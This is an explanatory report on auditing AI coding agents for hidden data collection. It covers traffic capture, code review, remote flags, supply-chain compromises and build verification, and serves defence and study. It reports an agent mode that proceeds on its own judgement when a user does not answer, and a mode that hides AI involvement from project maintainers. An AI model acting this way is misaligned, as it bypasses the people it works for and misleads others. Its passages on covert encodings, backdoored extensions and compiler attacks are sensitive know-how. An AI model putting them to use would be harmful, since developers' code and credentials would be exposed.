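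Recording everything that a client and its helpers send is difficult. McCanna explains that Linux can't capture the packets of a single process. Filtering by hostname finds only the destinations the auditor thought to include. McCanna's solution is a network namespace, which gives the client a private network connection. Any helper the client starts normally uses the same connection, so the auditor can record all their traffic. A service that was already running outside the namespace could still send data unseen.

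### xAI's response

On 13 July, the day after cereblab published the study, the uploads stopped without an update to the client. According to The Hacker News, cereblab ran version 0.2.93 six more times and saw no storage requests. The server was now sending the setting `disable_codebase_upload: true`. Another developer, Peter Dedene, received the same setting on a different account. Version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so xAI could have restarted the uploads without updating the client.

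An auditor who first tested version 0.2.93 on 14 July might have found nothing wrong with it, even though the identical file had uploaded whole projects two days earlier.

xAI publicly directed users to the `/privacy` command, which it said would disable retention and delete data that the client had already sent. cereblab also tested this command, and Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* quotes its finding that the command "does not change what leaves your machine". Arize adds that session records continued to upload in full with retention turned off. This is hard to reconcile with the six runs that produced no storage requests, unless the tests used different server settings.

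Cereblab objected that xAI was recommending a command that had not fixed the problem, according to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026). The server setting had fixed it for everyone, and cereblab argued that uploads should have been off by default. By 28 July, `/privacy` opened a settings page on coding data, retention and training, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026).

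Musk promised that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted", though outsiders have no way to verify this. On 15 July xAI released Grok Build's source code. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reports that the company also acknowledged retaining data by default during the early beta, except for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. The company said it had ended that default on 12 July.

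This conflicts with xAI's earlier marketing. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* quotes xAI's promise of "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". That could not have been true even without the bundles, because the agent's model ran on xAI's servers.

xAI has not fully explained why it collected whole projects. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, quotes Musk saying that keeping some data helps with debugging, and replies that debugging doesn't require a project's history or its secrets. xAI also hasn't said how many users it affected or how long it kept their data. The practical advice from The Hacker News is to replace any password or key that Grok Build might have sent, including those deleted from the current files.

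### What other captures have found

The broadest published comparison is Pye's *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, from the security company Chaser Systems. Pye intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Each agent had to explore a small Python game, add a leaderboard and do a few other tasks. Where possible, Pye ran each agent with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with the telemetry hosts blocked.

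| Agent | A notable result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Almost 1,000 telemetry requests in the default run, 2.4 MB in total |
| Codex CLI | All its own requests went to one address, with little telemetry beyond a session ID and version number |
| Copilot | Still contacted three telemetry hosts with telemetry set to "off" |
| Cursor | Uploaded full files to keep a copy in sync on its servers |
| Gemini CLI | Eight telemetry requests in the default run, each with a list of events |
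| Junie | Also sent text to a small OpenAI model when the user had selected one of Anthropic's |
| Zed | Sent one telemetry request before the user could opt out on the setup screen |

The Copilot result shows why an auditor should test an opt-out as well as read about it. With the opt-out on, requests to two of the three hosts had no content, but their headers still carried an identifier for the client. Requests to the third host seemed unaffected.

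Cursor uploads files, as Grok Build does, but Arize notes that Cursor discloses that it uploads code for indexing, a feature that helps the agent search a project. Two programs can therefore produce similar traffic even when only one vendor has told its users about it. Cursor also sent the user's time zone in a header named `x-cursor-timezone`. Claude Code's marker encoded less precise time zone information but hid it in a date.

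Blocking telemetry didn't stop any of the agents from working, but it changed what some of them sent. Gemini CLI tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry as before, probably because it kept retrying. When Pye blocked Claude Code's telemetry, empty requests to one of Anthropic's addresses rose from about 24% to 90% of the agent's requests. An auditor who blocks some traffic to simplify a recording may therefore record behaviour that other users never see.

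These results also go out of date. In Pye's captures, Claude Code sent telemetry to `statsig.anthropic.com`. In McCanna's, it went to Datadog, and Anthropic's current documentation lists `api.anthropic.com`. A company that blocked only the first host would no longer be blocking the telemetry.

Two comparisons looked for uploads like Grok Build's. The Hacker News reports that cereblab found none from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini CLI sent none in an idle test, but a usage limit interrupted the more realistic test. In October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, repeated the canary test on newer versions of all three. It ran each client three times and found no canaries and no Git bundle signature. The only large request outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, with no file contents.

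This is decent evidence that the three clients don't upload every project by default, but it can't exclude much more than that. A client that uploaded the project at random in half its sessions would pass three tests one time in eight. If the upload depended on the type of account or on a remote setting, more runs on the same machine would hardly help. The site clearly states that it used one prompt, one machine and default settings.

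Looking for the bundle signature was a sensible precaution because Git compresses the files inside a bundle, so a simple text search of the captured request would probably miss a canary. cereblab found the canary in Grok Build's upload only after rebuilding the project.

### Traffic that the proxy can't read

A client can ignore the proxy setting, and Pye found early on that some parts of the code editors did. Pye therefore used a transparent proxy, which the client could not bypass because it sits on the only route to the internet.

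A client can also refuse the proxy's certificate. Some programs use certificate pinning, accepting only particular certificates even if the machine trusts others. Grok Build did not, which made cereblab's job much easier. If a client does pin, the auditor will usually see a failed connection and learn that the channel exists, but not what it carries. Changing the client to accept the certificate may make the traffic readable, but the auditor is then testing a modified program.

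Even after decryption, the contents may be hard to interpret. Cursor packed its requests in a compact binary format and encoded some of the data again, and Pye could not fully make sense of them. A vendor that wanted to hide something could encrypt it inside the request so that only its own server could read it.

The way an auditor captures traffic can also determine whether a hidden behaviour appears. An auditor following the five steps above would have set `HTTPS_PROXY`, not the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting that switched on Claude Code's marker, so every recorded request would have contained an ordinary date. Pointing `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` at a logging server on the same machine would have activated the checks, but none would have matched unless the machine was set to one of the two Chinese time zones.

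wetlink made a similar mistake with Grok Build's opt-out settings, first reporting that the program ignored two of them. In fact wetlink's machine had environment variables that overrode the settings file. The correction came the same day, after a test in a clean environment.

### Small signals in expected requests

Grok Build's largest upload was unusual enough that a simple alarm on data volume might have caught it, but the same alarm would have missed the 152,102-byte bundle from the 47-file project. That bundle was smaller than most of the individual model requests Pye recorded from Claude Code, which were 200 to 300 KB.

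The three-bit marker was even smaller. It added at most two bytes to a request, which is 0.001% of a 200,000-byte request. Normal variation is far greater, since one extra line in a test log adds dozens of bytes. Even Grok Build's upload chunks, which were meant to be the same size, differed by up to 60 bytes.

Decrypting the request would have revealed the marker, but it would still have been easy to miss, because few people reading a 200 KB request would wonder why a date had slashes in it.

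A better test is to record pairs of requests that differ in one condition, such as the time zone, and compare them byte by byte. This would have exposed the slashes immediately with a custom gateway set, but not with a direct connection, so the auditor has to guess the right combination of conditions. Each request also contains identifiers and times that change on every run, so some differences will be unrelated to the condition being tested.

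A vendor could hide much more than three bits this way. If a client sent descriptions of ten tools, it could arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders without changing the length of the request. The choice of order could encode nearly 22 bits, enough to single out one user among a million.

Identifiers that change on every run are even harder to assess. Many of the requests that Pye published contain long, random-looking session or installation numbers. Most are probably ordinary identifiers, but properly encrypted data also looks random. A capture can show that a client sent such a number, but an auditor has to read the code to learn how the client produced it.

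## Can reading the program's code rule out hidden behaviour?

Reading a program's code can expose behaviour that runs only under certain conditions, as it did with Claude Code's marker, because the file includes branches that have never run. Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder, because a reviewer has to read all the code and keep up with new releases, and some of what determines the client's behaviour isn't in the file.

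### Taking a released client apart

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. This is easier with Claude Code than with most closed-source programs, because the installed file contains the application's JavaScript as text.

Bustamante (2026), in *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra*, describes an inspection of version 2.1.214. An AI model, Kimi K3, did the work and wrote the article. It went roughly like this:

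1. Standard tools identified the file as a 236 MB program built with Bun, which packs a JavaScript application and the software that runs it into one file.
2. The model extracted the strings, which are stretches of readable text. Those of 200 characters or more came to 24 MB and included most of the application's code.
3. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, decompiled the remaining machine code, turning it into approximate C. It found 72,108 functions, which turned out to be Bun's own machinery.
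4. The model had three AI sub-agents read the JavaScript. One checked the permission system, one checked the login code, and one listed telemetry events, feature flags and hidden tools.

The job took about an hour. The list included 1,282 telemetry event names and 287 places where the client reads a feature flag. The review also found six security weaknesses, none severe. One was that a mode named `acceptEdits` approves some file deletions without asking. But such an inventory could easily miss something like the marker, which was not a telemetry event, a flag or a hidden tool.

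minzique, in *How Claude Code actually works*, unpacks about 3,000 JavaScript modules per release and searches them for patterns such as network addresses and settings. One discovery was a billing label that the client writes into the system prompt in plain text. It gives the client's version and how the user started it, and a documented-looking variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER`, turns it off. The example comes from version 2.1.80, so Anthropic was already putting readable metadata in prompts before it hid some in an apostrophe.

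Pattern searches find only what the searcher thinks to look for. Even the simple encoding of the marker's lists hid them from a search for company names.

Dynamic analysis means running the program and examining its internal state. With a debugger, an auditor can pause the client at a chosen line and see its current values. Zechner (2025) found that Claude Code contained a function that checked for a debugger. Commercial programs often include such checks to discourage copying, so this is weak evidence of anything worse, but a program that can detect a debugger could also behave differently when one is attached.

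Instrumentation can also break when the vendor changes how it builds the client. jedi.be's *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level* describes a tool that monitored Claude Code's file reads until Anthropic quietly switched the client from Node.js to a native Bun program.

The bigger limitation is that a debugger shows only the code that runs. On most machines, the marker's function would have stopped after its first check. An auditor could force it to continue by changing a value in memory, but only after learning that the check existed. The two methods work best together, with the auditor reading the code to find a condition and then running it with that condition met.

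### What reviewers learned from the Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original, in a Claude Code release. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), the source map referred to a ZIP archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. *Inside Claude Code* identifies the version as 2.1.88 and counts about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that copies spread within hours, and quotes Anthropic blaming human error in packaging.

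Reviewers now had the original names and comments, which minifying removes. Much of what they found was more detail about telemetry that Anthropic already documented in general terms. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) lists the data the client reported at launch, including account and organisation identifiers, an email address if it had one, and the active feature flags.

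The evidence on error reports is less consistent. The Register found that the leaked client captured the working directory and the user's email address after an unexpected error. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (August 2026) says the client removes file paths and email addresses before an error report leaves the machine. Anthropic may have added this step after the leak, or the leaked client may already have removed the data at a later stage than the code The Register described.

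Other findings were new to users. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that matched prompts against phrases such as "this sucks" and apparently logged that the user was unhappy. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, considered this a measure of product health that did not affect the model's answers. Kim objected more strongly to a mode that removed signs of Anthropic's involvement from contributions to public software projects. The mode hid that involvement from the projects' maintainers, who might not use Claude Code themselves.

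Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source code for the names of other companies. The client could report which of 29 hosting environments it was running in, such as GitHub Codespaces or AWS Lambda, and its logging code recognised seven API gateways. Claude Code was therefore already using its ordinary logs to classify some users' routes before it had the marker.

The source also contained features that users did not have. According to AkitaOnRails, 44 flags covered finished but unreleased functions, including an always-on assistant called Kairos, and Anthropic set those flags to false when it built the public version. The Register found an experimental feature that could download and run instructions from a server, and warned that Anthropic might enable it for ordinary users by changing a remote flag. That would work only if the released program contained the feature, because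 a remote flag can't switch on code that the build left out. An auditor would therefore need to check the released file as well as the source.

None of these reviewers could have found the marker, because it first appeared in version 2.1.91 on 2 April, two days after the leak. Someone who read all 512,000 lines without missing anything could have correctly reported that Claude Code contained no such marker, but the report would have been out of date by the end of the week.

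### What xAI published

xAI released Grok Build's source on purpose, three days after cereblab showed that the client was uploading whole projects. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust, excluding blank lines and comments. Code for uploading to Google's cloud storage was still there, but one of its main functions now always returned an error saying that the upload was unavailable.

xAI released the code as a single commit, one saved change with no earlier history, so readers couldn't see when the company had added the uploads, how the code had changed, or what it looked like in the version that cereblab tested. They could learn what the published source would do, but the most interesting version was the one xAI had already replaced. Whether the published source matches the program that users download is a separate question.

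Amplifying's *Grok Build* adds that xAI pushes updates from an internal repository and does not accept outside contributions. Reviewers can at least compare those updates. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) describes one from 15 August that added a consent step and new safety checks for deleting old working copies but left the version number at 1.0.4. A review of Grok Build should therefore give the commit identifier as well as the version number.

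### How long would a full reading take?

SmartBear, which sells code-review tools, studied reviews at Cisco Systems and advises reading no more than about 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers miss too many defects. The table applies that rate to the leaked and published code, with OpenAI's Codex for comparison, using Willison's count of 950,933 lines.

| Program | Lines | Hours at 500 lines an hour | 40-hour weeks |
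|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | 512,000 | 1,024 | 26 |
| Grok Build | 844,530 | 1,689 | 42 |
| Codex | 950,933 | 1,902 | 48 |

These estimates are probably too low. Nobody can read code attentively for 40 hours a week, and the rate is for finding ordinary mistakes in a colleague's work, not behaviour that somebody has tried to hide.

The program also changes while people are reading it. Claude Code went from version 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 between 2 April and 29 June 2026, which is 105 version numbers in 88 days, or about 1.2 a day. At that rate, a single reader who needed 26 weeks would finish more than 200 version numbers behind, and a team of 26 that finished in a week would still be about eight behind.

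### Reading only what changed

A reviewer who has read one version can compare it with the next and read only the differences. If the program is minified, the reviewer first has to unpack both versions, restore the spacing and replace the arbitrary function names with neutral ones, so that a renamed function does not look like a new one.

Anyone who had compared versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 this way would have had a good chance of spotting the marker on the day it was released, because code that prints the date rarely needs two blocks of encoded text. But nobody published such a comparison until the end of June.

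The auditor also has to compare the right files. Schmalbach found that by version 2.1.196 the main Claude Code package was only a small wrapper, and the application was in separate packages for each operating system. An auditor who kept comparing only the main package would not have checked the application's code.

Release notes are no substitute. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, describes a change in version 2.1.198, released on 1 July. When Claude Code asked the user a question and got no answer for 60 seconds, it now went ahead on its own judgement. The release notes did not mention this, and the matching commit in Anthropic's public repository changed only the notes and a news feed. (Claude did most of the research for the article, as Alders discloses.)

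A user filed a complaint roughly six hours after the release notes appeared, and Anthropic reversed the default two days later. The marker lasted much longer because it didn't interrupt anybody's work. Users are quite good at detecting visible changes, so comparing versions is most valuable for finding changes they can't see.

Comparison can't reveal anything that was already in the first version, unless someone has reviewed that version in full.

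### How much does AI help?

AI greatly reduces the time needed to read a program's code. A person reading every line would have needed months to do what Kimi K3 did with Claude Code in an hour. This speed also makes it practical to check every release routinely, which almost nobody could justify with human reviewers. Deciding how much to trust a clean result is harder.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted simple backdoors in open-source network software and gave AI agents the compiled programs without the source. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. Across all models, 28% of the checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. At that rate, checking 105 clean releases would produce about 29 false alarms, and a person would have to investigate each one.

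In one especially worrying miss, the backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network packet. Opus 4.6 found the exact function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was normal for the program without checking where the command came from. Coding agents contain many functions that run commands for good reasons, so anyone reviewing their code would have to make this kind of judgement constantly.

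In Quesma's later ranking, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the top score was still 49%, but a version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Both results are from models released by early 2026, and newer ones are probably much better. The test was also harder than reading Claude Code in one respect, because compiled C loses most of the structure that minified JavaScript keeps.

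A vendor can deliberately make its code harder to read. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* gave Opus 4.6 a small password puzzle that an obfuscator, a program for making code hard to read, had disguised in different ways. The model solved the undisguised puzzle in under two minutes for 43 cents. It solved eight of the 20 versions that the researchers could score, and none of the seven with the heaviest combinations of disguises. The researchers then used the same model to write new disguises, which worked nearly as well.

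That result favours the vendor, but heavily disguised code is itself suspicious. A reviewer who can't decode part of a coding agent's code can still report where that part is and ask the vendor what it does.

### When the file is only part of the program

A typical feature flag in Claude Code is a line of code that looks up a named value and uses a default if no value has arrived. The value itself is not in the file.

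minzique gives a harmless example. For some signed-in users, Anthropic's server could return a setting called `coral_reef_sonnet`. If it was true, Claude Code let the Sonnet 4.6 model work with up to 1,000,000 tokens of text instead of the usual 200,000. Most accounts received an empty reply.

According to Bustamante, Claude Code's telemetry includes up to about 50 yes-or-no flag values. Fifty such values allow 2^50 combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, which is too many to test. Reading the code is far more efficient because each flag usually has only two branches, although the reviewer must also consider flags that affect each other. Anthropic receives the values, so it can see which combination a user has.

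Reading the code helps much less when the remote value is an address or a piece of text. openedclaude found that a remote setting could change where the leaked client sent its telemetry. A reviewer can tell from the code that the client will use whatever address it receives, but not what that address will be next month.

Settings for business customers can have even wider effects. The Register found that the leaked client checked a server hourly for managed settings and could apply them immediately. These could change environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which later switched on the marker's checks, and `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load extra code into programs as they start. Companies have good reasons to manage their employees' clients centrally, and the leaked version prompted users to approve changes that it classed as dangerous. According to Anthropic's changelog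 (2026), settings fetched from its servers for Team and Enterprise accounts have applied without an approval prompt since 31 October 2026. The client does reject a stored copy that fails verification.

An auditor can remove some of this uncertainty by turning feature flags off. In November 2026, Anthropic added another variable that does this, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. A review done with flags off applies to anyone who runs the same file with the same variable set, but less well to everyone else. In auto mode, for example, a client with flags off may prompt the user about or block actions that Anthropic's server would otherwise have checked.

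### Rice's theorem

No automated tool can correctly determine for every program whether it has hidden behaviour. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a particular behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that behaviour. Uploading a file without being asked is one example.

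The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will upload a file. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P in isolation, so that P can't send anything, and uploads a file if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but an auditor has only one program to check and may still be able to show that it is safe. The marker's function depended on a server address and a time zone and could write the date line in only eight ways, so developers could work out everything it did. Researchers have also produced a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, does what its specification says. The leaked Claude Code source was about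 50 times as long, and nobody has published a comparable specification for it.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects any program it can't clear. For example, a tool that rejected every program with network access would never approve one that secretly uploads data, but it would also reject every coding agent that uses a cloud model.

The more practical obstacle for a coding agent is that it normally sends files to a server and runs the commands that come back. A reviewer might prove that one version of the client has no other route for data and checks permissions before every command. But the client's next action can still depend on a reply the server hasn't sent yet, and the reviewer can't determine that reply from the client's code.

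## How can users know that the program they run is the one that was reviewed?

A review covers one particular file. If the reviewer publishes that file's checksum, a number calculated from every byte, users can calculate the checksum of their own copy and see whether the two match. Changing a single apostrophe in a file produces a completely different checksum. With SHA-256, a common type, someone would need about 2^256 attempts (roughly 10^77) to make an altered file with the same checksum.

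That answers the question for one file at one point in time. It doesn't help much if the reviewer read the published source code but the user runs a compiled program, or if the client updates itself overnight.

### From the source code to the user's disk

A client passes through several steps on its way to the user, and each gives someone a chance to substitute a different program.

| Step | What someone could substitute | Who could do it |
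|---|---|---|
| Source code | Extra code in the client or in a library it uses | A developer, or an intruder in the code repository |
| Build | Code that is not in the source | Whoever controls the build machine or the compiler |
| Signing and publishing | A harmful release under the vendor's name | Someone who steals a signing key or a publishing account |
| Registry | A look-alike package or an unauthorised upload | A stranger with an account, or someone exploiting a flaw |
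| Marketplace | An altered copy of a genuine release | Someone who can write to the marketplace's storage |
| Automatic update | A different version, perhaps only for selected users | Whoever controls the update server |

Accounts that publish software are an obvious target for attackers. According to Hive Pro's *Attackers Hijack Open VSX Extensions to Spread GlassWorm Malware*, attackers stole the credentials of a developer on Open VSX in January 2026. Open VSX is a public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor and other code editors. The attackers released harmful updates to four genuine extensions, which had more than 22,000 downloads in total. The updates looked legitimate because they came from the right account.

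Registries can also have flaws. Loungou (2025), in *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*, describes a weakness in Open VSX's automated publishing system that could have allowed unauthorised uploads. An audit found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but the registry deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) later announced automatic scanning of extensions at publication. The January attackers encrypted the harmful part of their code and decrypted it only when the extension ran, which makes it harder for a scanner to recognise.

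Automatic updates deliver bad releases as quickly as good ones. Claude Code's native installation updates itself in the background and, by default, gets new releases immediately. Anthropic also offers a "stable" channel that is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. The delay gives other people time to discover a bad release, but it may also hold back security fixes. A week's delay would have made little difference with the hidden marker, which went unreported for 89 days.

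### The Cursor marketplace incident

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The attacker got in with the help of data that Cursor's own coding agent had collected. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the route:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. The attacker obtained this key from Fireworks.
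2. The key opened a store of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training.
3. A few of the sessions contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used and found more credentials there.
4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker put files directly on the cache, the store of copies from which the marketplace delivers extensions.

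cereblab's tests had already shown a coding agent sending keys and passwords to its vendor without removing them. The Cursor incident shows why that is dangerous even if the vendor has no bad intentions. Some users' secrets ended up in a training dataset, and from there they helped an attacker reach thousands of other users.

The account of how this chain began comes mainly from Cursor. Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports a second breach there on 24 October. Uber and Notion also traced incidents to Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, notes that the timelines are consistent but that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' incidents. Fireworks had not explained how the attacker first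 got its credentials.

### What the altered extension did

Cursor's *Security notice* says that the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. It collected details such as the machine's name, username, Git email address and public network address. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) adds that the extension sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that appeared to hold credentials.

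The extension also tried to install a backdoor in the older sense of hidden access. It added the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for remote login, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in.

Turning on remote login failed on most machines because it requires administrator rights that the extension didn't have. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, also found bugs in the code for this step. But if a Mac's owner had already enabled remote login, the backdoor was ready to use. The attacker could therefore probably have entered some machines, but far fewer than the 5,000 figure suggests.

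Users had little chance of noticing. The attacker had added 66 lines in front of the genuine code, which still worked, and the new lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension.

It is unclear who discovered the alteration first. Hall's company, Phorion, which sells security monitoring for Macs, reported detecting it, and researchers at OpenSourceMalware published their own analysis. Cursor says it removed the extension as soon as the alteration was detected. In Cursor's account, the intruder was discovered before the attack on the marketplace. If that order is right, Cursor had by then disabled the key it gave Fireworks, but the attacker could still use credentials copied earlier.

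The first warning, in October, named only version 2.1.313, and Cursor added 2.1.312 two weeks later. Until then, someone with an altered copy of 2.1.312 could have read the warning and wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

A correct version number would not have shown that a package was genuine, because an altered package had the same number as the genuine release. The October notice gave SHA-256 checksums that identified the altered Mac and Windows packages exactly.

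### Which check would have caught it?

Comparing checksums with Open VSX would have caught the substitution. Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from that registry, which never held the altered copies, so the checksums would have differed. Cursor could have checked each file automatically before delivering it, and an outsider could have downloaded the extension from both places and compared the copies.

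Open VSX's scanning could not have helped, since the attacker never uploaded anything to Open VSX.

VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, addresses this problem with repository signing, in which the marketplace signs each extension and the editor checks the signature before installing it. Ecosyste.ms' *node-ovsx-sign* describes an open-source alternative to Microsoft's signing software that works with the same check. An attacker who could write to the cache but lacked the signing key could not have made a valid signature. If editors installed the altered copies, as the reports indicate, either Cursor wasn't enforcing such a check or the attacker bypassed it.

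Cursor says that the attacker never reached its app release system and that no release signing keys were exposed. The editor's signature would have been valid but wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't cover extensions that the editor loads later.

### When the published program is the problem

None of these checks would have protected the users of two AI extensions that Koi Security investigated. Both were in Microsoft's official VS Code marketplace and secretly sent users' code to servers in China. The Hacker News (2026) reports 1,340,869 installs for one and 151,751 for the other, about 1.49 million in total.

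The extensions worked as advertised. To suggest the next line of code, they sent about 20 lines around the cursor to a server, which is normal for this kind of tool. Koi found three other channels that the publishers had not disclosed:

- When a user opened a file, the extension sent the entire contents. It did so again after every edit.
- The server could order the extension to collect up to 50 files from the project, without any action by the user.
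- An invisible page inside the editor loaded four commercial analytics packages, which could fingerprint the device and track what the user did.

Koi suggests that the operators may have used the profiles to decide whose files were worth taking, which is plausible. Its statement that 1.5 million *developers* trusted the extensions is a little imprecise, because one developer with two computers can account for two installs.

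The extensions were spyware, but a valid signature would still have correctly shown that they came from their publishers and that nobody had altered them on the way. Finding the problem required watching the traffic and reading the code, the methods described in the previous two sections. Claude Code's marker was a milder example of the same problem, in a file that carried Anthropic's genuine signature.

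Still, it matters that everyone gets the same file. Koi's findings could warn every user of these extensions because the extensions weren't tailored to individual users.

### Unofficial copies

Some users never get the vendor's program. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours of the Claude Code source leak in March, criminals were spreading malware on GitHub through fake copies of the leaked code. Pluto Security describes copied extensions on Open VSX that name a genuine project as their source but contain extra code, which creates a lasting identifier for the machine and reports to the attacker's server. Anyone who reviewed the repository named on the listing would not see the added code.

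A less clear case is a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. OSV's *MAL-2026-4371* (2026) records that a publisher called `@bonsai-ai` had repackaged Claude Code 2.1.141 for Windows as a 228 MB program, with no source, build script or checksum. Amazon's scanner classified the package as malicious on the grounds that users had no way to verify it, and this classification applied even if the program was identical to Anthropic's release. OSV withdrew the entry a week later without giving a reason, so the package can't be called proven malware.

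The scanner's argument was also too strong. Anyone could have downloaded Anthropic's own package for that version and compared the two programs. A match would have shown that this copy was genuine, but not that the publisher's next update would be.

A marketplace's "verified" publisher badge shows that the publisher controls a web domain, but it involves no check of the code. A reply to Nethanel's *Python Extension verification request* on Cursor's forum explains that the publisher needs a domain that links to the Open VSX listing and a listing that links back.

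### Signatures, build records, public logs and reproducible builds

A vendor signs a program with a private key that only the vendor should have. The signing software calculates the file's checksum and uses the key to produce a signature for it. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one byte of the file has changed, the check fails.

Signing the program with a key stored away from the download site is better than putting a plain checksum on the download page. As go-tool-base's *Secure Releases* points out, an attacker who can replace the program on a site can also replace the checksum beside it. Without the key, the attacker can't make a valid signature for the replacement.

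| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code signature | Someone with the vendor's key signed this exact file | Whether the file is safe, and whether other users got the same one |
| Build provenance | A particular build system made the file from a particular version of the source | Whether the source and the build system are honest |
| Public release log | The release is on a list that anyone can inspect | Whether anyone has examined it |
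| Reproducible build | The published source compiles to exactly this file | Whether the source and the compiler are honest |

**Build provenance** is a signed record of how a file was made. The documentation of Vigils, a small software project, explains that this record gives users more information about a program's origin than a code-signing certificate alone, because it links the program to an exact public version of the source code, which they can read. GitHub calls these records "attestations", but they are different from the hardware attestation that can show what a server is running.

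ShieldNet-360, another small project, makes such records without a permanent signing key that could be stolen. GitHub confirms the identity of the build job, a certificate authority called Fulcio issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. But someone who gained control of the build instructions could still get a genuine record for a harmful program.

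A record also helps only if someone checks it. Qlty, a tool for developers, publishes these records, but its `qlty upgrade` command checks them only if the user adds `--verify-attestations`. Otherwise it runs an installer that skips the check.

**A public release log** makes it harder to send one user a special version. The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't quietly change or remove old ones. Logs such as Rekor do this with a tree that combines the entries' checksums in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one checksum remains. Changing any old entry would change that final checksum. Proving that a release is in a log of 1,048,576 entries takes 20 checksums, because 2^20 = 1,048,576.

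If a client refused any update that was not in the log, a vendor could still make a special version for one customer, but that version would have to appear in the public log. Somebody has to watch for such entries, and watchers need to compare the log's top checksum with each other to make sure the operator isn't showing them different logs. Since the log usually contains only a checksum of each release, a watcher who spots an unexplained release may have no copy of the program to examine.

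**A reproducible build** lets outsiders check whether a program was built from its published source. They compile the source with the same tools and settings the vendor used and compare the result with the vendor's file. For this to work, the vendor has to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time, the folder name or the order in which the compiler reads files. Outsiders have to leave the vendor's signature out of the comparison because they can't produce it.

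A matching checksum is strong evidence that the program is the one that was reviewed, particularly if several people get the same result independently. A different checksum is harder to interpret, because it could come from a backdoor or just from a timestamp recorded during the build.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reproducible builds still depend on the compiler, the program that turns source code into a program the machine can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three stages:

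1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source of the system's login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. The login source stays clean, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the source of *the compiler itself* and inserts both changes whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source.

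Now all the source code is clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password. If a user recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the installed version puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. If everyone used the same corrupted compiler, a reproducible build wouldn't expose the attack either, because they would all get the same corrupted file.

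David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The method, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code *s*, and the independent compiler T. Then:

1. Compile *s* with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

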